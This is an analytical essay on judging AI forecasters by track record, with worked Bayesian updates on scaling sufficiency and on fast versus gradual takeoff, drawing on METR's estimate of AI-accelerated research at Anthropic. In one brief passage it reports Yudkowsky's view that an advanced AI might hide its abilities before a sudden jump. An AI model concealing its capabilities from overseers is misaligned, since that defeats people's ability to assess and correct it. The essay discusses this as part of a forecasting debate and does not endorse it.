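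Individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The result is a problem for judging long-run claims by track record. An algorithm that extends trends gives no estimate of the risk of human extinction, so its accuracy is no reason to prefer one view of 2100 to another. A person who scored well by forecasting in much the same way may not deserve extra trust about 2100 either.

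The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. On this evidence, the more accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about these risks than the others.

### Could so few questions have revealed a link?

A person's score over 38 questions is partly luck, and luck weakens any correlation between scores and beliefs. If the long-run beliefs themselves are measured without error,

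expected correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences in skill. For k questions,

reliability = k × ρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between people's scores on one question and their scores on another.

Suppose ρ is 0.02, a guess that allows for a lot of luck on each question. If everyone answered all 38 questions, reliability would be 0.44, and a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry about AI would appear as about 0.20. A study with 169 participants would have about a 74 percent chance of finding a statistically significant result. If the true correlation were only 0.1, the chance would be about 13 percent. So the tournament could probably have detected a moderate correlation but could easily have missed a weak one.

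Having fewer answers per person makes a true correlation harder to detect. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024), each participant forecast 15 questions. On the same assumptions, 15 questions would cut the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 from 74 to 47 percent.

The participants were also unusually good forecasters. A narrow range of skill makes a link between near-term accuracy and long-run views harder to detect, and so does a set of questions on which predicting no change usually works. Restricting the analysis to the four AI results wouldn't solve the problem. Scores on them would probably be strongly correlated, but mainly because anyone who expected fast progress did well on all four. Those scores could then correlate with worry about AI even if every participant were equally skilled.

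### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A survey by the website AI Digest asked people around the start of 2025 to forecast AI progress by the end of that year. Its 421 respondents came mainly through the site's newsletter and X posts, so they were not a representative sample. Epoch AI reports that 73 percent said they had professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90 percent expected them by 2040. Three quarters thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

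| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 = human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
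| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except for Cybench. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents were also overconfident about revenue, since only 58 percent of their 80 percent intervals contained the result, compared with 87 percent for SWE-bench Verified.

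The accurate benchmark forecasts directly support the view that AI would keep improving quickly, provided that people who expected slower progress would have forecast lower scores. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than the other respondents, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

The result also makes a large difference unlikely. The reported p-value of 0.39 implies a 95 percent interval from about 0.09 points in favor of the early group to 0.24 points in favor of the late one, while individual scores spanned about eight points. However, that interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling respondents. The five benchmark questions all concerned the same year, and faster or slower AI progress that year could have favored one group. We can also learn little about thorough skeptics from the comparison, because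 few respondents expected human-level machines after 2040.

Luck affected individual rankings as well. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best known FrontierMath score from 2 to about 24 percent. The median forecast was well below the final result before the announcement and somewhat above it afterwards. A forecaster's score on that question therefore depended partly on when they took the survey.

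### Todd's comparison of forecasters

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. He found that company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic, and suggests that anyone who read their "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have done fairly well.

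Todd first checked the rough figures in his March 2025 article and judged about three to be on track and three or four too slow. He then compared his five formal forecasts for the LEAP panel with those of the panel's experts, its superforecasters and the public. For company leaders, he used their earlier predictions, and he also included other surveys and scenarios.

| Question | Earlier forecasts | What happened |
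|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above the other groups' averages | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80 percent of the time, end of 2026 | Most 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

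The LEAP comparison is the most reliable part, because the groups answered the same questions in advance. But many of the questions were about how fast AI would improve or earn money, so one cause could explain most of the misses. Todd points to one such cause, which is that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so almost everyone's forecasts were too slow on several questions at once.

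The verdict on company leaders is harder to interpret. Leaders choose what to predict and how to word it, and people remember their boldest statements. Reading "six months" as anything up to 18 months is also a correction made after seeing the results. A fair comparison would allow everyone the same extra time, or record the leaders' probabilities on the panel's questions.

The panel's experts weren't the best available forecasters on every question. Todd forecast 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The median AI Digest respondent had already predicted 40 percent by the end of 2025, and was right. These respondents were mostly junior people who expected rapid progress, and their success on this question is clearer evidence for that expectation than for their general judgment.

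Not all of Todd's own expectations were too low. His median forecast for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he thinks may prove too high. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. A supporter of the normal-technology view could fairly count that result as evidence for it, since the result would have been less likely if capable AI transformed the economy almost at once.

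### Does skill carry over?

Forecasting skill seems to last. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) compared the 500 best and 500 worst forecasters on the site Good Judgment Open and found that the gap between them persisted over the years. Some of this gap would appear by chance if the ranking used people's average scores for the whole period, but the paper also cites controlled experiments in which top forecasters kept their lead.

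Evidence that forecasting skill extends to new subjects is more mixed. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The platforms' probabilities generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some very important areas.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September. Some experts he consulted doubt that there is an anomaly. One reason for doubt is that a few years of fast progress could make good forecasters wrong repeatedly for the same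 reason.

Skill may not carry over to different types of question either. Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Claims about long-run risk are often conditional, for instance on what kind of AI people build first.

AI researchers' record shows that a group can lose its accuracy. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews a 2016 survey of 352 experts, who predicted six near-term milestones too early and six too late, with only one outcome falling outside their 90 percent interval. But when more than 1,000 researchers answered a survey in December 2024, their median date for AI solving a Millennium-type problem was about 2054, according to Todd, which was almost 30 years too late. A reader who trusted the later survey because of the earlier one would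 have been misled about mathematics.

Individual rankings are also an unreliable guide, because a forecaster can outrank most others and still be wrong. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third among the AI Digest survey's 421 respondents. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, her review of her next set of forecasts, reports that her January estimate of the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked clearly too low by early March. She may still have beaten most people, since nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress.

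A ranking can also depend on when someone compiles it. Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic, forecast that no single system would solve more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of 2025. Another person gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the first forecast as correct and the second as false, so at the end of 2025 Marcus looked like the better judge. Nine months later OpenAI published its solution to a Millennium Prize problem, although Marcus had dismissed a forecast of such progress in mathematics as "pure fantasy".

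### How much each route supports

The direct route moderately supports the view that AI would advance quickly. The tournament alone favors the experts' faster expectations by a factor of perhaps 2 to 4, and later results mostly agree, though they partly repeat the same evidence. The support for a claim about catastrophe is much weaker, a factor of 1.4 to 2 in the example above. For someone who thinks fast progress is equally likely with or without a catastrophe, the factor would be exactly 1, which means no support.

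So far, the two groups' track records give almost no reason to prefer either group's estimates of long-run risk. The experts made better forecasts about AI, but that doesn't show that they have better judgment in general. The superforecasters made large errors about AI despite their general record. Someone who had sided with them on AI risk purely because of that record should now do so less confidently, but this doesn't justify adopting the experts' estimates instead.

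Past errors are more useful for judging forecasts of AI progress over the next year or two. If a group has underestimated progress several years running, readers can reasonably expect its next forecast to be somewhat low too. The correction should be modest, because forecasters learn. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected his mistakes in late 2025, and *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* shows both groups raising their expectations.

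The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030, which will let the institute check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and the experts at 9 percent. A yes would favor the experts' forecast by a factor of 9, while a no would favor the superforecasters' by a factor of less than 1.1.

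## Two theses worked through: scaling sufficiency and discontinuous takeoff

Scaling sufficiency and discontinuous takeoff need different evidence. The main question for scaling is what has driven AI progress since the start of 2025, while for takeoff it is whether AI has begun to speed up its own development and, if so, how smoothly. The starting credences and likelihoods in both calculations are illustrative, and changing them changes the results a good deal.

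### Versions of scaling sufficiency and of its denial

The scaling sufficiency thesis has two mutually exclusive versions. In the pretraining version, developers could reach human-level AI just by making initial training runs on text and other data ever larger. In the broad version, that would not be enough, but they could succeed by also scaling up reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses when it answers.

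Skeptics of scaling sufficiency also hold different views. Some expect an early wall, with scores on hard tests leveling off during the 2020s. Others expect a late wall, where scores keep climbing for years but the same methods never produce AI that matches people across all kinds of tasks. One reason might be that training works poorly on tasks whose answers software can't check.

Suppose that at the start of 2025 someone gave 10 percent credence to the pretraining version and 30 percent to each of the other three, which makes 40 percent for the thesis as a whole. Those figures already reflect earlier results, such as GPT-3 and the first reasoning models.

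### What believers and skeptics predicted

The most striking results since then are in mathematics. The best AI score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest problems, was about 5 percent when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). AI also solved a Millennium Prize problem that month.

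Giving these results a high likelihood under scaling sufficiency would be hindsight, because people who believed in scaling did not expect them so soon. Todd forecast that AI would reach 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030. He also gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems by December 2027, partly because he thought finding new ideas might be much harder than solving difficult problems with known answers.

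Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who did predict it, in July 2025. His was the forecast that Gary Marcus called a fantasy. Marcus gave no probability, so how much the result counts against him depends on the probability a scorer assigns to his remark. The result favors Todd's forecast over his by a factor of 7 if he meant 1 percent, and by a factor of 1.4 if he meant 5 percent. Marcus's remark also fits the early wall better than the late one, so the result counts mainly against the early wall.

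Marcus was right that no single system would solve more than four of his hard tasks by the end of 2025. But most believers in scaling would also have thought this likely for such an early date, so the result hardly changes the odds that scaling is sufficient.

The results in mathematics need grouping because they could all have the same cause, which is that developers learned how to train models on problems with checkable answers. Giving separate factors of 2 to the olympiad gold medal, the FrontierMath gains of 2025, Tier 4 and the Millennium problem would produce a combined factor of 16. The calculation below instead uses one likelihood for the 2025 results and another for the 2026 results given the earlier ones. Together they favor the broad version over the late wall by a factor of only 2.5.

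### The training run that didn't grow

The AI Futures Project estimates that no leading company did a training run in 2025 substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February. This estimate has different implications for the two versions of the thesis.

If pretraining alone drives progress, companies had a strong reason to attempt a larger run, so the chance that none would do so might be only 30 percent under the pretraining version. Under the broad version it might be 50 percent, since companies could get more from spending the computation on reinforcement learning. Taken alone, the absence of a larger run would then favor the broad version by a factor of about 1.7.

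Combining it with what happened in mathematics has the larger effect. The pretraining version gives little reason to expect large gains without a larger run, so suppose they were 10 percent likely under that version and 50 percent likely under the broad one.

| 2025 record, with no much larger run | Pretraining version | Broad version | Factor for the broad version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics stalls | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.9 |
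| Large gains in mathematics | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 8.3 |

The highest known FrontierMath score rose from about 24 to 41 percent during the year, and AI won an olympiad gold medal. Supporters of the pretraining version had expected such gains to come from a larger pretraining run, but they came without one. If mathematics had stalled instead, those supporters could have said, correctly, that nobody had tested their version.

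Supporters might answer that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already gained in pretraining. That may be true, but if developers need reinforcement learning to bring those abilities out, the broad version is the correct one.

Other measurements suggest the same cause. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted later data. For three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within the same few months, so the analysis can't separate the effects of the two changes. *METR Time Horizons* similarly reports that the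 length of task AI can complete has doubled about every 3.5 months for recent models, compared with METR's original estimate of 7 months. These measurements largely describe the same progress as the mathematics results, so they help explain it but should not add another large factor.

Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a programming benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. The three measures that did accelerate are weighted heavily toward programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. This pattern is roughly what someone who expects a late wall would predict. However, WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change.

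The case against the pretraining version depends heavily on the estimate about training runs, which the AI Futures Project calls extremely uncertain. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that some company secretly carried out a much larger run, and that such a run would have made the gains 40 percent likely under the pretraining version. The likelihood of the 2025 record under that version is then

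0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.105

Under the broad version it is still 0.25, because that version made the gains equally likely with or without a larger run. The factor between them falls from 8.3 to 2.4.

The 2026 results are weaker evidence for choosing between the versions, because training runs may have grown again. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training computation could explain the high scores of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

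### The update on scaling sufficiency

Each likelihood in the table is conditional on the rows above it.

| | Pretraining version | Broad version | Early wall | Late wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence at the start of 2025 | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| No much larger training run in 2025 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Large gains in mathematics in 2025 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Tier 4 nearly solved and a Millennium problem solved by September 2026 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.03 |
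| No more than four of Marcus's tasks solved by the end of 2025 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Likelihood of the record | 0.0008 | 0.0135 | 0.0004 | 0.0057 |
| Credence afterwards | 1% | 68% | 2% | 29% |

Credence in scaling sufficiency rises from 40 to 69 percent, a Bayes factor of 3.4. Almost none of that credence is now on the version of the thesis in which scaling pretraining is enough. This record therefore lets both someone who said in 2025 that pretraining would not be enough and someone who said that scaling would work claim support.

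The early wall has also been ruled out, so the dispute is now mostly between the broad version and the late wall. The result depends on how the denial's prior probability was divided between the two walls, and on how likely the gains in mathematics were if the late wall is real.

| Change to the inputs | Credence in scaling sufficiency |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| The early wall had 80% of the denial's weight | 83% |
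| Counting WeirdML, with no acceleration 40% likely under the thesis and 60% under its denial | 60% |
| The late wall had all of the denial's weight | 55% |
| The late wall made the mathematics results as likely as the broad version did | 49% |
| Both of the last two changes | 33% |

With the last set of inputs, the thesis loses credence even though progress was much faster than its supporters expected. A skeptic who always expected AI to excel at mathematics without becoming generally capable predicted the results at least as well as the broad version of the thesis did, and the failure of the pretraining version still counts against the thesis. But the skeptic has to show that they held this view in 2025. Someone who adopts the late wall after seeing the results should give it the small weight it had beforehand.

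More mathematics scores will do little to settle the remaining disagreement. Questions about work that software can't grade, or about jobs that take months to learn, would help more if the two sides can agree in advance on how likely each answer is.

### How Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about takeoff

Both men in the main debate over discontinuous takeoff were less certain than their roles suggest. Christiano argued for gradual change but gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten. His main argument is that anyone who can build a remarkable machine could usually have built a slightly worse one a little earlier. The worse one would still be valuable, so a well-funded industry would build it first, and progress would be gradual.

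Yudkowsky points to human evolution. The step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to science and nuclear weapons. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so a small change could suddenly make their descendants much better at it. He argues that AI companies do select for usefulness, and would have made any simple change that greatly increased it.

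They also disagree about what people would see beforehand. Christiano expects the world economy to grow extraordinarily fast before AI becomes vastly superhuman. Yudkowsky thinks regulation could keep imperfect AI out of most industries until it is too late to matter, and that an advanced AI might hide its abilities. His view is therefore compatible with an economy that looks almost normal until the jump.

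In their debate, Christiano treated hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in AI as a sign of how strange the world would become first. Yudkowsky was mildly skeptical that investment would reach that level. Annual spending on data centers and their equipment has since reached about $840 billion in the United States alone (Furman, *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, 2026). This favors Christiano somewhat, though neither man thought the level of investment was central to their disagreement.

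### What the olympiad bet was worth

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives the terms of the one bet that Christiano and Yudkowsky found. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance, and Yudkowsky 16 percent, that in some year from 2022 to 2025 an AI built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad would win gold. A gold medal would favor Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of 2, or one bit (3 decibans). Four years without one would favor Christiano's by a factor of 1.1 (0.92 ÷ 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

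Systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. But the factor of 2 compares two people's forecasts about a mathematics contest. It doesn't measure how much the result favors a discontinuous takeoff, which people disagreed about.

| Basis for the factor | Bayes factor for a discontinuous takeoff | Credence, starting from 30% |
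|---|---|---|
| A commenter's suggested update | 1.05 | 31% |
| The final forecasts, 16% and 8% | 2 | 46% |
| Christiano's own planned update | 2.3 | 50% |
| Yudkowsky's 16% and Christiano's first figure, 4% | 4 | 63% |

Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his credence in a "hard takeoff" from 30 to 50 percent. He gave gold an overall chance of 8 percent, which implies he thought it 13 percent likely given a hard takeoff and 6 percent likely otherwise. To be consistent, he should have planned to lower his credence in a hard takeoff to about 28 percent if there was no gold.

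He gave the 4 percent figure early in the discussion, before looking at past problems and medal thresholds. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he explained that the two men had also used different wordings. Some of their early statements covered anything that existed by the end of 2025, while the bet required an AI built before the contest. Using 4 percent would double the factor, but he had replaced that figure before making the bet.

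The commenter who proposed 1.05 thought neither man had spent enough time on the question for the result to mean much, but would have updated more if AI had won in 2022. It won in the last year that counted. Another commenter pointed out that the bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, when the real question was whose model of AI was right. Christiano accepted that neither he nor Yudkowsky had particularly careful views, and that it would be reasonable not to update much.

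The way AI won gold weakens the evidence further. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond them. Christiano had said that gold without the hardest problems would change his views less. He had also pointed out that with four attempts, AI might well get an unusually easy set of problems.

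He had expected gold to suggest that takeoff depended more on engineering effort and social facts than on smooth improvement from scaling. But an OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* said the company had used a reasoning model without tools or "narrow, task-specific methodology". A general model that improved through scaling fits Christiano's picture better than the event he had imagined does, so a factor between 1 and 1.5 for a discontinuous takeoff seems more reasonable than 2.3.

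Even before the outcome was known, Christiano thought the bet would provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous, because theorem proving had attracted little investment and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Yudkowsky complained that he had offered several better tests, such as whether anyone would spend $10 trillion on training one AI model, which he considered likelier on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano also considered that unlikely, and remarked that worldviews are seldom falsified and more often "modestly undermined".

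### METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress

The more important evidence came in November 2026 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

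Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the figure was 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might have been less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

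METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Applying that share to the index gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old pace. Lifland and colleagues used this figure in their forecasts.

Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. But METR does not seem to have been looking for this result. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

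A doubled pace of progress requires a much larger increase in what researchers can do. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from the estimate:

1. Capability depends on better algorithms and on more training computation. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, the increase in labor has to be the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
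3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase needed today is perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic employees informally report a figure of about 12. Cotra concludes that the process could compound very quickly. But by the same arithmetic, a tenfold gain in labor has only doubled the pace, so other limits are holding progress back strongly.

### A jump, or fast continuous growth?

A doubled pace brings two years' worth of progress in one year, and even METR's upper figure brings only three years' worth, so neither is a jump in itself. The argument is about what comes next, and the available figures are consistent with very different futures.

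In one of their calculations, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.2 times its normal rate in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November. If the pace keeps growing by the same proportion every six months, it will reach 3.4 times the normal rate by November 2027. If instead the part above the normal rate keeps growing by the same proportion, as it did from 0.2 to 0.7, the pace will reach 9.6 times the normal rate. Both paths are smooth curves through the same two points, but the first brings about 2.5 years' worth of progress in the twelve months to November 2027 and the second about 4. In its April analysis, Epoch AI also found that several accelerating curves fitted the data well, so it could not settle on a growth rate.

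Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the view that progress made a single step with Mythos and otherwise kept its old rate, because their scores continue to rise faster than the old trend. One could argue for that view by looking only at public models. Even then, the step was small for a discontinuity. Anthropic measured Mythos at 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, which is about five months of ordinary progress.

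The leap on FrontierMath's Tier 4 doesn't require a jump in ability either. In the model Epoch AI uses to combine benchmarks,

chance of solving a problem = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a is how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. If ability rises steadily, the score on a set of similarly hard problems stays near zero for a long time, climbs quickly and then levels off near 100 percent.

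Yudkowsky's side can accept all of this and still expect a jump in what matters. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose IQ grows smoothly, tripling every year. Hardly anyone notices when it goes from 5 to 15, but it transforms society when it goes from 66 to 200. Christiano answers that if test scores are the wrong measure, Yudkowsky should name a better one, such as the money people pay for AI's work, and Christiano will predict gradual change in that too.

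Christiano chose economic output as his measure, and AI's effect on it has been modest. Furman ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the data center boom. He estimated that building data centers had raised US output by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6 percent with the accompanying rise in share prices. The effect is small mainly because about three quarters of the investment is spent on imports. These figures measure extra spending, though, and would be much the same if the data centers turned out to be useless. Evidence on productivity is more relevant, and Furman separately calls the signs of a gain "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026) also finds only small effects on productivity and employment so far, and attributes the recent rise in productivity growth to causes that predate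 generative AI.

Each side can explain why AI research has become much faster while the economy has barely changed. Christiano's side can say that AI now speeds up AI research moderately, the intermediate stage he predicted would come before AI that is great at it. Companies' revenue is growing quickly, and productivity could follow. Yudkowsky's side can say that the laboratories are pulling ahead while the rest of the economy shows little effect, as he expected before a jump.

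A rough calculation needs a third view, which is that AI will keep improving steadily without greatly speeding up its own development. Each row is again conditional on the rows above it.

| | Jump | Fast continuous growth | Steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting credence | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Hundreds of billions of dollars a year invested in AI | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
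| AI roughly doubles a leading company's pace by late 2026 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Small effects on productivity so far | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Credence afterwards | 23% | 74% | 3% |

The doubled pace is less likely under a jump than under fast continuous growth, because Yudkowsky expected the time between mediocre and great self-improvement to be very short, and a moderate speed-up that lasts for months fits that view less well.

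His supporters could object that a feedback process leading to a jump would also begin with a smaller speed-up, and that Christiano's view implied larger economic effects by now. If the doubled pace was 30 percent likely under both views, and small productivity effects were only 30 percent likely under fast continuous growth, credence in a jump rises to 63 percent. Christiano's supporters could reply that a few months is too soon for large economic effects. If small effects were 80 percent likely on their view, and the doubled pace was only 5 percent likely before a jump, credence in a jump falls to 10 percent.

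Credence in steady growth ends at about 3 percent in all three calculations. In the first, it would end at 10 percent if METR's estimate is so unreliable that a result like this was 10 percent likely under steady growth. So the evidence weighs much more clearly against steady growth than for or against a jump. Someone who began with 60 percent on steady growth, 30 percent on a jump and 10 percent on fast continuous growth would, using the likelihoods in the table, raise their credence in a jump to 48 percent.

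Christiano's prediction could also fail without any jump in capability. He said that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one. If AI became capable enough to double output during 2028, the preceding four years would include 2024, 2025 and 2026, when output grew at ordinary rates, so he would be wrong even if every index of AI capability had risen smoothly. The two sides would therefore need to decide whether they are forecasting capability or output before they score the next few years. If they choose capability, repeated measurements like METR's would be a good test. Progress that sped up through 3, 5 and 8 times the old rate over many months would favor Christiano, and progress that went from 2 to 20 times the old rate within weeks would favor Yudkowsky.
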